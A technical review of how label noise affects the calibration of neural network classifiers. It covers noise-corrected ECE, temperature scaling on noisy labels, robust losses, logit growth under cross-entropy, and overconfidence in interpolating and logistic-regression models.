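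The same formula gives the observed frequencies in a class-averaged calibration curve. If a class is correct for a fraction q of the entries in a bin, it matches the noisy label for a fraction (1−e)q + e(1−q)/(K−1). With ten classes and 20% noise, a network that is classwise calibrated on clean labels has a curve on noisy labels that runs straight from (0, 0.022) to (1, 0.8) instead of along the diagonal, which is the usual pattern of overconfidence. The always-certain model with 80% accuracy on clean labels gives the same two endpoints when tested on clean labels. A curve through these points is therefore evidence of overconfidence only if one knows which labels the test used.

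All of this assumes that, for a given clean label, the noise is independent of the network's prediction. Artificial symmetric noise, drawn afresh for the test set, satisfies this assumption, but human errors may not, because an image that misleads annotators can also mislead a network. Suppose a network has confidence 0.95 on every image and gets 10% of them wrong, and the annotators make exactly the same mistakes. Its accuracy is then 0.90 on clean labels and 1.00 on noisy ones. The network is overconfident by five percentage points on clean labels but looks underconfident by five on noisy ones, the opposite of what the formula predicts.

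### The noisy posterior is underconfident on clean labels

Ideally, a network trained on noisy labels with cross-entropy outputs the noisy posterior. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, prove that these probabilities are not calibrated for clean labels. Their noise model extends symmetric noise by letting the probability of a wrong label, w(x), vary with the input. All the wrong classes must still be equally likely, and w(x) must stay below (K−1)/K for K classes, or 90% for ten classes, so that the clean label remains more likely than any other.

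Under these conditions, the noisy posterior is a weighted average of the clean posterior and the uniform distribution, which gives every class 1/K:

$$\eta^n(x) = \bigl(1-\lambda(x)\bigr)\,\eta(x) + \lambda(x)\,\tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf 1, \qquad \lambda(x) = \frac{w(x)\,K}{K-1}$$

As with symmetric noise, the order of the probabilities stays the same, so a network that learns the noisy posterior loses no accuracy on clean labels. But the probability of the top class falls wherever there is noise, except on inputs for which all classes were already equally likely.

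The proof then groups inputs that share the same noisy posterior. Accuracy within a group is the average of the clean posteriors for the top class, and each of these is at least as high as the noisy one. Accuracy is therefore never below confidence, and it is strictly higher on some share of the inputs if the noise changes the posterior at all. For example, the blurred photograph from earlier has a clean posterior of 0.8 for cat and a noisy one of 0.59. Photographs like it show cats 80% of the time, so a confidence of 0.59 is 21 points too low.

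Class-dependent noise falls outside these conditions. Olmin and Lindsten argue that the negative result still matters for more complex noise, because if training on noisy labels does not guarantee calibration in this simple case, it cannot guarantee it for any wider family of noise that includes this case.

The theorem concerns the noisy posterior itself, so it does not show that a network that has memorised its labels is underconfident. Olmin and Lindsten assume, without proof, that a network first approaches the noisy posterior during training and then moves away from it as it overfits. This assumption fits the evidence that networks learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels.

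An experiment with 5,000 points in two classes that form concentric circles illustrates the first phase. One small network was trained on clean labels and another with 20% of the labels flipped, and both were stopped early. On clean test data their accuracies were close, at 99.2% and 98.4%, but the second network's predictions were visibly less confident.

### Robust loss functions

Some researchers replace cross-entropy with a robust loss, meaning one for which the best possible model under clean labels is also the best under noisy labels. A common example is mean absolute error, which is like the Brier score but adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. It is a symmetric loss, meaning its values for all possible labels add up to a constant.

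Robustness of this kind does not lead to calibration. Suppose there are two classes, the clean posterior of the first is 0.8, and the network gives it a probability f. The expected mean absolute error is

$$2 \times 0.8\,(1-f) + 2 \times 0.2\,f = 1.6 - 1.2f$$

which is lowest at f = 1. With 20% symmetric noise, the noisy posterior is 0.68 and the expected loss is 1.36 − 0.72f, which is also lowest at f = 1. The noise has not changed the best answer, so the loss is robust. But a model that gives this class a probability of 1 is right only 80% of the time, so it is 20 points overconfident on clean labels. Cross-entropy on the same noisy labels leads to a probability of 0.68, which is 12 points underconfident.

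A loss is strictly proper if the true probabilities are its only minimum. Olmin and Lindsten prove that no robust loss can be strictly proper, because a strictly proper loss has its minimum at the clean posterior when the labels are clean and at the noisy posterior when they are noisy, while a robust loss needs a minimum common to both cases. They also show that for every symmetric loss, there is some data distribution for which a model that minimizes the loss is uncalibrated. For mean absolute error with two classes, the best model is calibrated only if the class of each input is certain.

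A robust loss does not prevent memorisation. Olmin and Lindsten trained networks with 500 hidden units on MNIST with 0%, 30% and 50% symmetric label noise. With cross-entropy, the networks fitted nearly all the labels within 500 epochs (passes through the training set), and their accuracy on clean test images fell. With mean absolute error, a robust loss, test accuracy stayed high when training started from random weights. But when it started from the weights of the cross-entropy networks, mean absolute error also led to overfitting, and the training loss fell lower than it had from random weights. The networks that started from random weights therefore seemed resistant to noise because they got stuck before reaching the minimum that the theory describes.

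### Recovering clean calibration from noisy labels

If only noisy test labels are available but their error rate is known, one can solve the accuracy formula for A:

$$\hat A = \frac{\tilde A - \frac{e}{K-1}}{1 - \frac{eK}{K-1}}$$

With ten classes and 20% noise, a noisy accuracy of 0.761 gives (0.761 − 0.022)/0.778 = 0.95, the clean accuracy in the example. Nobody has to find out which labels are wrong, because calibration needs only the average accuracy in each bin. Penso, who developed the method with Lior Frenkel and Jacob Goldberger, uses it to correct adaptive ECE:

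1. Bin the held-out predictions as for ordinary adaptive ECE, and find the share in each bin that matches the noisy labels.
2. Convert this share into an estimate of clean accuracy with the formula above, and replace any result below 0 or above 1 with the nearer limit.
3. Compute adaptive ECE with these estimates in place of the measured accuracies.

The limits in step 2 are needed because chance can produce an impossible accuracy. For example, if 82% of the predictions in a bin match the noisy labels, the formula gives an accuracy of 1.03. Dividing by $1 - eK/(K-1)$ magnifies chance errors. With ten classes, they grow by a factor of 1.3 at 20% noise and 1.8 at 40%. With two classes, the factors are 1.7 and 5. Noisy labels therefore require a larger test set. When Penso repeated the correction on many noisy versions of the same chest X-ray labels, the results varied less as the set grew.

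For other kinds of noise, the noise transition matrix T takes the place of e. In each bin, one tabulates how often the network predicts class r while the noisy label is s. If the noise depends only on the clean label, this table $\tilde M$ equals MT, where M is the same table for clean labels. The clean accuracy is the sum of the diagonal of M:

$$\hat A = \operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\tilde M\, T^{-1}\bigr)$$

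### Temperature scaling on noisy labels

Temperature scaling also needs held-out labels, and these may contain as many errors as the training labels. The noise lowers the measured accuracy, so the network looks too confident and the fitted temperature is too high. *Attended Temperature Scaling* (2018) tested the standard method on four combinations of network and dataset with random noise in the held-out labels, and found that it missed the best temperature even when only a few percent of the labels were wrong.

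Penso measured the damage on three medical datasets: HAM10000, with skin lesions in seven diagnostic categories; PathMNIST, with colon tissue in nine classes; and ChestX-ray14, with chest X-rays that show one of 14 diseases or no finding. The networks learned from the original labels, and symmetric noise then corrupted 20% of the held-out labels used to fit the temperature. The corrected version, called noisy temperature scaling, chooses the temperature that minimises the corrected adaptive ECE. For ResNet-50, the adaptive ECE on clean test labels was:

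| Dataset | No scaling | Fitted on clean labels | Fitted on noisy labels | Fitted on noisy labels with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 4.59% | 1.63% | 11.81% | 1.52% |
| HAM10000 | 3.51% | 1.98% | 18.75% | 3.04% |
| PathMNIST | 11.50% | 2.23% | 13.00% | 2.42% |

Without the correction, temperature scaling made all three networks worse than no scaling. The accuracy formula predicts errors of about this size. The HAM10000 network matched 91% of the clean labels, which by the formula means it matched about 73% of the noisy ones. Fitting its confidence to the noisy accuracy would therefore leave it about 18 points underconfident on clean labels. The same calculation gives about 13 points for ChestX-ray14 and 17 for PathMNIST.

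Penso varied the noise rate from 0% to 40% and found that the temperature fitted without noise correction rose linearly with it. More flexible methods were also affected by the noise. Matrix scaling, which applies a fitted linear transformation to the logits, had an adaptive ECE of 27.35% on PathMNIST.

*TransTS* (2026) attributes the failure to the same cause and calls the result "over-calibration". Its method adapts logit scaling to the noise level and is consistent, meaning that with enough data the calibrator approaches the one that clean labels would give. In its experiments, TransTS outperformed eleven other methods that adjust a trained network and five that act during training.

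### When the noise rate is unknown

The corrected accuracy depends on the assumed noise rate. In the bin with confidence and accuracy of 0.95, assuming 10% noise when the true rate is 20% gives an estimated accuracy of 0.84, so the bin still looks 11 points overconfident. The rate must also count only wrong labels. If a nominal 20% includes replacements that happen to match the clean label, the true rate is 18%, and using 20% gives an accuracy of 0.97 instead of 0.95. On PathMNIST, Penso found that a wide range of assumed rates around the true one still worked much better than no correction.

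The rate can also come from training. In a second experiment, Penso put the same noise into the training and held-out labels and added a final layer to the network that multiplied its probabilities by a learned matrix. The product had to fit the noisy labels, so the matrix could serve as an estimate of T, and removing the layer afterwards left a network that predicted clean labels. With 20% noise, the adaptive ECE on clean test labels was:

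| Dataset | No scaling | Fitted on noisy labels | Corrected, T known | Corrected, T estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, diseases only | 21.34% | 10.48% | 3.33% | 6.43% |
| ChestX-ray14, all images | 18.22% | 12.02% | 4.64% | 7.28% |
| HAM10000 | 4.78% | 19.12% | 4.44% | 6.52% |
| PathMNIST | 3.36% | 12.30% | 2.33% | 2.63% |

At this noise level, temperature scaling corrected with the estimated matrix always worked better than uncorrected temperature scaling, but on HAM10000 it was worse than not scaling at all. Uncorrected scaling helped on the chest X-rays because those networks were already so overconfident that even too high a temperature improved their calibration.

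With less noise, the estimate failed on the full set of chest X-rays. At 5% noise, the adaptive ECE was 12.8% with the estimated matrix, compared with 5.86% without correction and 4.29% with the true matrix. Penso attributes this to class imbalance, since more than 60% of the images have no finding, and knows of no reliable way to estimate the matrix from such data.

A single set of noisy labels generally does not determine the error rates without further assumptions. If an annotator labels 30% of cases positive, perhaps 30% are positive and the annotator makes no mistakes, or perhaps 20% are positive and the annotator mislabels one negative case in eight and no positive ones. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that for two-class problems the error rates can be determined from three annotators' labels, or from two annotators' labels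 and the classifier's scores. The annotators must do better than chance, and among cases of the same true class, their errors must be independent of each other and of the scores.

Their estimator corrects each label instead of each bin. If an annotator labels a fraction a of the true negatives and a fraction b of the true positives as positive, the estimator replaces each label L (1 for positive, 0 for negative) with (L − a)/(b − a). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, a positive label counts as 1.125 and a negative one as −0.125. The average of these values in a bin is an unbiased estimate of the true share of positives. Without the correction, the estimate is biased, and adding more test cases does not remove the bias, nor does a majority vote among the annotators in general.

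Hanada and Futami tested the method on four tabular datasets with simulated annotators. On ACSIncome, the average ECE of several kinds of classifier was 6.58% before scaling. Temperature scaling raised it to 12.22% with uncorrected labels and lowered it to 3.00% with corrected ones. On MEPS, temperature scaling raised the ECE even with corrected labels, from 10.65% to 12.09%. On real human labels from CIFAR-10N, grouped into animals and vehicles, histogram binning without correction lowered the ECE measured against the annotators' labels from 2.8% to 0.5%, but raised it against the original CIFAR-10 labels.

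A different approach, *LWCal* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), does not need the noise rate. It gives less weight to held-out labels that the model's own probabilities contradict, then fits a rising curve from the old probabilities to new ones. The weights cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on an input that the model got wrong. This is a serious weakness when the model is very overconfident, because the method gives less weight to the correct labels that reveal the overconfidence.

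The tests used nine two-class tabular datasets with clean test labels. The models were mainly random forests, which average many decision trees. Over all noise levels, the mean ECE fell from 0.188 to 0.113, compared with 0.057 for a calibrator fitted on clean labels. At 20% noise, ECE fell from 0.197 to 0.074, but at 40% it rose from 0.185 to 0.198.

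## Why fitting noisy labels drives confidence towards certainty

A network that has memorised a finite set of noisy labels tends to be overconfident, because cross-entropy is then lowest when it gives every training label a probability of 1. Whether it also gives probabilities close to 1 on new inputs depends on how it behaves between its training points. With unlimited data, a network trained on noisy labels would instead output the noisy posterior, which is underconfident on clean labels.

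### The gradient of cross-entropy

Each training step moves the logits against the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as a logit rises. For one example with label y, as Feng and colleagues write it, the gradient for the logit of class k is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log \hat p_y)}{\partial z_k} = \hat p_k - \mathbb 1[k = y]$$

The last term is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. These K values form the one-hot label, so the gradient is the list of predicted probabilities minus that label. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the label is the first class, the gradient is (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). A training step therefore raises the first logit and lowers the other two, even though the model already predicts that class. The gradient reaches zero only when the labelled class has a predicted probability of exactly 1, which no finite logits can produce.

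Conflicting labels for the same photograph would stop this growth. If a training set contained ten copies of one photograph, eight labelled "cat" and two labelled "dog", their gradients would add up to zero at probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and training would not push the network's confidence any higher. But most training sets contain each photograph once, with one label, and an overparameterised network can fit each label separately.

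A similar balance limits the overall size of the logits for as long as the network gets some training labels wrong. Suppose a two-class network fits 80% of the training labels and gives every prediction the same confidence p. Its average loss is

$$-0.8 \log p - 0.2 \log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at p = 0.8. Larger logits would lower the loss on the labels it fits but raise it by more on the others. Once the network also fits the remaining 20%, the loss becomes −log p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1. If that 20% consists of wrong labels, memorising them removes the only thing that kept confidence at 0.8.

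### Logits that grow without limit

*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Logit Normalization, 2022) splits the list of logits into a direction, which determines the predicted class, and a magnitude. When a network has fitted all its labels, it can lower the training loss by increasing the magnitude alone. The table multiplies the logits 2, 1 and 0 by a common factor and gives the loss for two possible labels:

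| Factor | Confidence | Loss if the label is the first class | Loss if the label is the third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 4.14 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 10.01 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 20.00 |

When a network has fitted a training example, the labelled class has the largest logit, so multiplying all the logits by a growing factor pushes the loss on that example towards zero. If the network misclassifies a new input, the same scaling increases the loss almost in proportion to the factor.

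Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs without added label noise. After epoch 150, when the learning rate dropped by a factor of ten, the average loss on test images rose entirely because of the images that the network misclassified. The loss on correctly classified images kept falling, and ECE also rose. Confidence can therefore rise faster than accuracy even without added label noise. Memorising wrong labels makes the problem worse if it also causes more mistakes on new inputs.

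For linear classifiers, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that the logits grow without limit. They assume that some weight vector $w_*$ classifies every training example correctly. With two classes, one can flip the signs of the inputs in one class so that $w_*^\top x_n > 0$ for every example n. The main steps are:

1. At any finite weights, a small move in the direction of $w_*$ lowers the loss on every example, so the gradient cannot be zero.
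2. With a small enough step size, gradient descent on a smooth loss drives the gradient towards zero.
3. The weights must therefore grow to infinity, and the probability of every training label approaches 1.

Soudry and colleagues also find the rate. After t steps the weights are approximately $\hat w \log t$, where $\hat w$ points in the direction of the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training points. Its length is such that $\hat w^\top x = 1$ at those points. If one ignores a remainder that is usually bounded, the confidence for an input with $|\hat w^\top x| = m$ is

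$$\frac{1}{1 + t^{-m}}$$

After 1,000 steps, confidence is 0.999 at the nearest training points and 0.97 on a new input half as far from the boundary. After a million steps, confidence on the new input also reaches 0.999. As training continues, a linear classifier's confidence approaches 1 on every new input not exactly on the boundary, whether or not the prediction is right.

The growth is slow, since multiplying the number of steps by ten adds only a constant to each logit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training on such data as mainly increasing the size of the weights while their direction changes slowly. Real training also stops after finitely many steps. A penalty on large weights, such as weight decay, gives the loss a minimum at finite weights, which fits Guo and colleagues' finding that less weight decay went with worse calibration.

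Deep networks nevertheless reach large logits in practice. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, trained ResNeXt-50 networks on three image datasets and averaged the two largest logits over the training examples:

| Dataset | Largest logit | Second largest logit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.58 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.62 | 5.46 |
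| SVHN (house numbers) | 11.53 | −4.19 |

An example with the average CIFAR-10 logits has a confidence above 0.99999.

### From training points to new inputs

Because the logits of a deep network are not a linear function of the input, the network can be certain at the training points without being certain everywhere. Chidambaram and Ge add an assumption, which they call regularity, that the logit of the training label barely changes near many of the training points. They report experiments that support this assumption.

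When the gaps between the logits are large, confidence stays high even if the gaps shrink considerably. With ten classes, it stays above 0.99 as long as the largest logit exceeds each of the others by at least 6.8. The average gap on CIFAR-10 was 14.2, so the gap for a new image could be half that and the prediction would still have 99% confidence. This does little harm on clean test labels when the new image is close to a correctly labelled training image, but near a mislabelled one the network gives nearly all the probability to a wrong class.

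Networks reproduce training noise on new inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, relabelled 30% of the dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set as cats and trained a ResNet until it fitted every training label. On the test set, it classified about 30% of the dogs as cats, and its predictions for the other classes were unaffected. If it had learned only the most common label for dogs, it would have made few such errors.

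### The ideal fit and the memorised fit

Feng and colleagues compare two end states of training on noisy labels, one with unlimited data and one in which the network has memorised a finite training set. They do so for ordinary training and for forward correction, a method of Patrini and colleagues that uses the noise transition matrix T. The network outputs probabilities for the clean classes, multiplication by T converts them into probabilities for the noisy labels, and the loss compares the result with the label in the data:

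$$-\log\Bigl(\sum_k T_{k,y}(x)\,\hat p_k(x)\Bigr)$$

Feng and colleagues give the method the true T, so estimation errors cannot explain a failure.

With unlimited data, a network learns the noisy posterior under ordinary training and the clean posterior under forward correction. Measured against clean labels, the corrected network is perfectly calibrated and as accurate as possible. The uncorrected network loses accuracy only on inputs for which the noise changes the most probable class. This happens with the blurred photograph, whose clean posterior is 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog, when annotators label 40% of cats as dogs. The uncorrected network predicts "dog" and is right 20% of the time, while the corrected one predicts "cat" and is right 80% of the time.

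Feng and colleagues also state that the uncorrected network always has an ECE above zero on clean labels. Their proof averages each input's calibration gap, but ECE first groups inputs with the same confidence, so errors within a group can cancel. Suppose 52% of inputs are like the blurred photograph, and the other 48% have a clean posterior of 0.867 for cat and 0.133 for dog. The same annotators give the second group a noisy posterior of 0.52 for cat. The network then has a confidence of 0.52 on every input. Its accuracy is 20% in the first group and 86.7% in the second, which averages to 52% overall, so its ECE is zero. The claim therefore needs further conditions, such as symmetric noise, under which Olmin and Lindsten proved that accuracy is never below confidence.

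When the network memorises the noisy labels, ordinary training gives each one a probability of 1. Forward correction also leads to certainty. Its loss is the negative log of a weighted average of the entries in one column of T, with the network's probabilities as weights, so the loss is lowest when all the weight is on the largest entry. For example, with three classes and symmetric noise at rate 0.3, the column for an image with the noisy label "dog" is (0.15, 0.70, 0.15). The loss reaches its minimum of −log 0.70, or about 0.36, only when the network gives "dog" a probability of 1.

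Under symmetric noise, the largest entry in each column of the transition matrix is the one for the noisy label itself, so corrected and uncorrected networks make the same predictions. Under other kinds of noise, their predictions can differ. Feng and colleagues construct a matrix in which 45% of birds and 40% of dogs are labelled "dog", so a memorising network with forward correction predicts "bird" with certainty for every example labelled "dog".

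Confidence is therefore 1 everywhere in the memorised case, with or without correction, so ECE equals 1 − accuracy.

Forward correction slows the approach to this state. Its gradient for the logit of class k is $\hat p_k - q_k$, where $q_k$ is the probability that the clean class is k, given the noisy label and the network's current predictions. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 and the other two classes 0.01 each, but the noisy label is "dog". Ordinary cross-entropy has a gradient of −0.99 for the logit of "dog". With forward correction, $q$ for "dog" is 0.045, so the gradient is −0.035. This still pulls the network towards the noisy label, but 28 times more weakly. Feng and colleagues call the softening an illusion because longer training still ends in memorisation.

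### The assumption of one label for every input

The memorised case assumes a training set that contains every possible input exactly once, with a single noisy label. Ordinary training then produces certainty because each input has only one label. If each input had many independent labels, the best prediction would be the share of each label among them, which approaches the noisy posterior as the number of labels grows.

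The assumption of complete coverage is less realistic, because a new photograph almost never matches a training image exactly. For real data, the formula therefore follows only if the network is as certain about new images as it is about the training images. In that case, ECE still equals 1 minus accuracy, but the accuracy depends on which classes the network predicts between the training points.

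The accuracy that Feng and colleagues derive for the memorised case may also not hold for fresh test labels when an input's class is uncertain. They compare the memorised label with the hidden clean label of the same training example, and under symmetric noise at rate e the two agree with probability 1−e. A fresh test label for the same input is a separate draw. For the blurred photograph with a clean posterior of (0.8, 0.2, 0) and a noisy posterior of (0.59, 0.26, 0.15), a memorised noisy label matches a fresh clean label with probability 0.59 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.52, compared with 0.70 for the example's own clean label. The ECE on such photographs would therefore be 0.48 instead of 0.30. The two values are the same if every input has only one possible clean label.

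### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

How wrong labels affect predictions between the training points varies from one learning method to another. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify methods by their test error as the training set grows without limit. With K equally common classes, the three outcomes are:

| Type of overfitting | Limiting test error |
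|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest error that any model can reach |
| Tempered | Above the lowest possible error but below that of random guessing |
| Catastrophic | 1 − 1/K, the error of random guessing |

The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example, is a simple example of tempered overfitting. With enough data, that example is so similar to the new input that its label is effectively a fresh noisy label for that input. The rule's predictions therefore contain noise at the same rate as the training labels, however large the training set becomes.

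*Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir, 2025) shows that one interpolating rule for two classes can overfit in three ways, depending on an exponent β. The rule takes a weighted vote of the training labels, with weights of 1/distance^β, so at each training point that point's own label outweighs all the others. When β equals the number of input dimensions, wrong labels are outvoted everywhere except at the mislabelled points, and overfitting is benign. With a larger β, only a few close neighbours matter, and the rule errs in whole regions around wrong labels. With a smaller β, distant points have so much influence that the rule can miss the general pattern even when there is very little noise.

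Barzilai and colleagues define catastrophic overfitting more broadly than Mallinar and colleagues. They count a method as catastrophic if its error can stay above some constant however low the noise rate is. Under Mallinar and colleagues' definition, even a function that ignores the input everywhere outside the training set can count as tempered.

The evidence for neural networks mostly points to tempered overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues trained a wide ResNet to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 to 40,000 training images and various shares of flipped labels. Networks that fitted all the labels made more errors on clean test images when more labels were flipped, and more data did not remove the difference. The same happened with a three-layer network on a simpler task, in which every input had the same clean label. When the researchers trained on images of house numbers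 and stopped early, error approached the benign level as the dataset grew.

Mallinar and colleagues also prove a theorem for kernel regression, which approximates very wide networks, but it concerns squared error on numerical targets. Their results for deep networks are empirical and come from moderately sized datasets, and they leave open whether trained networks can overfit benignly on some tasks. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Minimal Nets and Typical Nets, 2024) provides theory for certain networks that fit noisy two-class labels exactly.

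### The calibration of two interpolators

These categories describe only which class a model predicts and don't determine its confidence. Suppose there are ten classes, each input determines its clean label, and symmetric noise corrupts 20% of the labels. Two interpolators both have a confidence of 1 on every new input. The first is benign and predicts the clean label. The second copies a noisy label that is independent of the one in the test set, as the nearest-neighbour rule does when there is plenty of training data.

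The benign interpolator is always right on clean labels and right 80% of the time on noisy ones. The copying interpolator matches 80% of the clean labels and, by the earlier formula for accuracy on noisy test labels, 64.4% of the noisy ones. The resulting measurements are:

| Interpolator | Test labels | Accuracy | ECE | Points on the pooled calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Clean | 1.00 | 0 | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |
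| Benign | Noisy | 0.80 | 0.20 | (0, 0.022) and (1, 0.80) |
| Copying | Clean | 0.80 | 0.20 | (0, 0.022) and (1, 0.80) |
| Copying | Noisy | 0.644 | 0.356 | (0, 0.040) and (1, 0.644) |

Low error on noisy data does not imply calibration. The benign interpolator has the lowest possible error on the noisy labels, since nobody can predict which labels the noise will change, but it is still 20 points overconfident on them. More training data would not reduce this overconfidence.

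For any noise rate e, the ECE of the copying interpolator on noisy labels is

$$2e - \frac{K}{K-1}\,e^2$$

At low noise rates this is nearly 2e, because noise in the training labels and noise in the test labels both cause mismatches. A catastrophic interpolator with a confidence of 1 would have an ECE of 0.90 on either set of labels.

### Overlapping classes and a single temperature

Chidambaram and Ge show that temperature scaling, which seems a natural remedy for logits that are too large, can fail when classes overlap, so that the same input can belong to more than one. Label noise creates such overlaps. If annotators confuse cats with dogs, for example, a photograph of a cat can carry either label.

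Their one-dimensional example has K classes in pairs. In the first pair, the inputs of one class are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and those of the other over the interval from α to 1 + α. The two classes overlap between α and 1, where an input belongs to each with probability 1/2. The other pairs have the same layout, and all the pairs are far apart. With α = 0.4, 60% of all inputs fall in an overlap.

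An interpolator fits the single label of every training point in the overlap. Chidambaram and Ge assume that the logit of that label stays almost constant within a distance of K/(4N) of many training points, where N is the size of the training set. This distance is half the average gap between neighbouring points when the two intervals overlap completely. Under this assumption, the model behaves much like the nearest-neighbour rule in the overlap, giving one class a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

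They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the amount by which the expected log loss exceeds its lowest possible value. Even if the temperature is chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities, the error is at least of the order of

$$\Bigl(1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{K}\Bigr)\log K$$

with high probability over the training set. It grows with the number of classes at the same rate as the error of uniform guessing.

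A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the classes the model did not choose all have the same logit. Dividing the logits by a larger temperature takes probability from the chosen class and spreads it evenly over the K−1 others, although only one of them is possible. In the overlap, the best result gives the chosen class 1/2 and each other class 1/(2(K−1)). The correct answer is 1/2 for each of the two possible classes. The KL divergences are:

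| Number of classes | Best single temperature | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.45 | 6.21 |

Temperature scaling is still better than uniform guessing here, but it can only move the model's predictions towards uniform. It cannot separate the second possible class from the impossible classes, because the trained model gave them all similar logits.

Chidambaram and Ge extend the result to inputs of any dimension, if the classes are roughly balanced and many of them overlap substantially with a small, fixed number of others. Symmetric noise does not meet the overlap condition because it makes every class overlap with every other. In the previous example, a temperature that made the benign interpolator assign 0.8 to its predicted class and 0.022 to each other class would match the noisy posterior exactly.

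The theorem does not imply a high ECE either. When two classes overlap completely, the rescaled model in the calculation has a confidence of 1/2 and is right half the time, so its top-class ECE is zero even though its full list of probabilities is badly wrong. Experiments are needed to find out how trained networks behave, and Chidambaram and Ge do report high ECE after temperature scaling in their experiments on overlapping data.

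### A learner that memorises noise but hardly uses it

A model can fit every noisy label without being overconfident on new inputs. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, gives an example called the memorise-and-smooth learner. Each input consists of a number from 0 to 7 and 16 random bits. The clean label depends only on whether the number is at least 4. Noise flips the label with probability 0.2 for even numbers and 0.1 for odd ones, so even the best possible model has an error of 15% on noisy labels.

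The learner stores all its training examples in a table. If an input is in the table, it returns the stored label, right or wrong. Otherwise it ignores the 16 bits and returns the majority label among the training examples with the same number. There are 524,288 possible inputs, so with 4,096 training examples, fewer than 1% of new inputs are in the table.

Nikolaou compares it with other learners by their expressed information, which measures how much the prediction on a new input varies when one trains the learner again on fresh data. It is 0 bits if the prediction never changes and 1 bit if both classes are equally likely. Every exact interpolator stores the same amount of label noise, about 2,437 bits in this example, but the learners express very different amounts of it. Excess error is the error above the unavoidable 15%:

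| Learner | Expressed information (bits) | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

Nikolaou proves that this is more than a correlation. With two classes, suppose a learner's most common prediction on each input is the best one, and let π(x) be the probability that retraining changes it. The excess error is then the average of

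$$|2\eta_1(x) - 1|\,\pi(x)$$

where $\eta_1(x)$ is the probability that the noisy label of x is 1. With unlimited data, the nearest-neighbour rule departs from the best prediction as often as the noise flips a label. This gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for even numbers and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for odd ones, or 0.10 on average. The measured value of 0.125 comes from a finite training set.

The memorise-and-smooth learner outputs classes without probabilities. If it gave every prediction a probability of 1, its ECE on noisy labels would be about 0.15. If it instead used the predicted class's share of the vote for inputs outside the table, its probabilities would be close to 0.8 for even numbers and 0.9 for odd ones, since each vote includes about 512 training examples. It would then be almost perfectly calibrated on noisy labels, even though it had memorised every wrong label in its training set.

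This version of the learner avoids overconfidence because its output changes abruptly between a training input and its neighbours, which the regularity assumption of Chidambaram and Ge rules out. Mallinar and colleagues note that a benign interpolator needs such abrupt changes when inputs have few dimensions, and that very wide and deep networks may have them. An ordinary network was not a benign interpolator on Nikolaou's task. When Nikolaou trained one with 512 hidden units to fit all the labels, its excess error rose from 0.051 with 256 training examples to 0.075 with 4,096.

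## Overconfidence in models simple enough to solve exactly

Growing logits explain why a model that fits every label becomes overconfident, but smaller models may be overconfident too. Deep networks are too complicated to settle this by calculation. For linear classifiers with random Gaussian inputs, formulas give the exact calibration in the limit of many examples and parameters. Simulations of moderate size match these formulas closely.

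### Logistic regression with the right model and plenty of data

Logistic regression for two classes computes a single logit, the weighted sum $w^\top x$ of the $d$ numbers in the input. It turns the logit into the probability of class 1 with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training chooses the weights that minimise cross-entropy.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, studied this model under ideal conditions. The labels really do come from a logistic model with true weights $w_*$, and there are many more examples (n) than parameters (d). They prove that the fitted model is still overconfident at every confidence p between 0.5 and 1. As n and d grow together with d/n fixed at a small value, confidence exceeds accuracy by about

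$$C_p \cdot \frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0$$

This effect does not appear in classical statistics, which keeps $d$ fixed while $n$ grows. The gap is then a random error of order $1/\sqrt n$, as likely to be negative as positive.

The overconfidence comes from errors in the fitted weights $\hat w$. Errors in directions unrelated to the label make $\hat w$ longer, so the fitted logit of a new input is roughly its true logit plus noise. A large fitted logit is partly due to this noise, so the true logit is smaller on average.

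Suppose $w_*$ has length 1, so that the true logits have a variance of 1. By the approximation of Bai and colleagues for small d/n, the noise in the fitted logits has a variance of about 4.84 d/n, which is 0.48 with ten examples per parameter. A fitted logit of 1.10, or a predicted probability of 0.75, then corresponds to an average true logit of 1.10/1.48 = 0.74. Given the spread of true logits around this average, such predictions are right about 67% of the time. They are right 70% of the time with 20 examples per parameter, and 74% with 100. The real gaps between confidence and accuracy are slightly larger, because logistic regression also overestimates the component of the weights along $w_*$.

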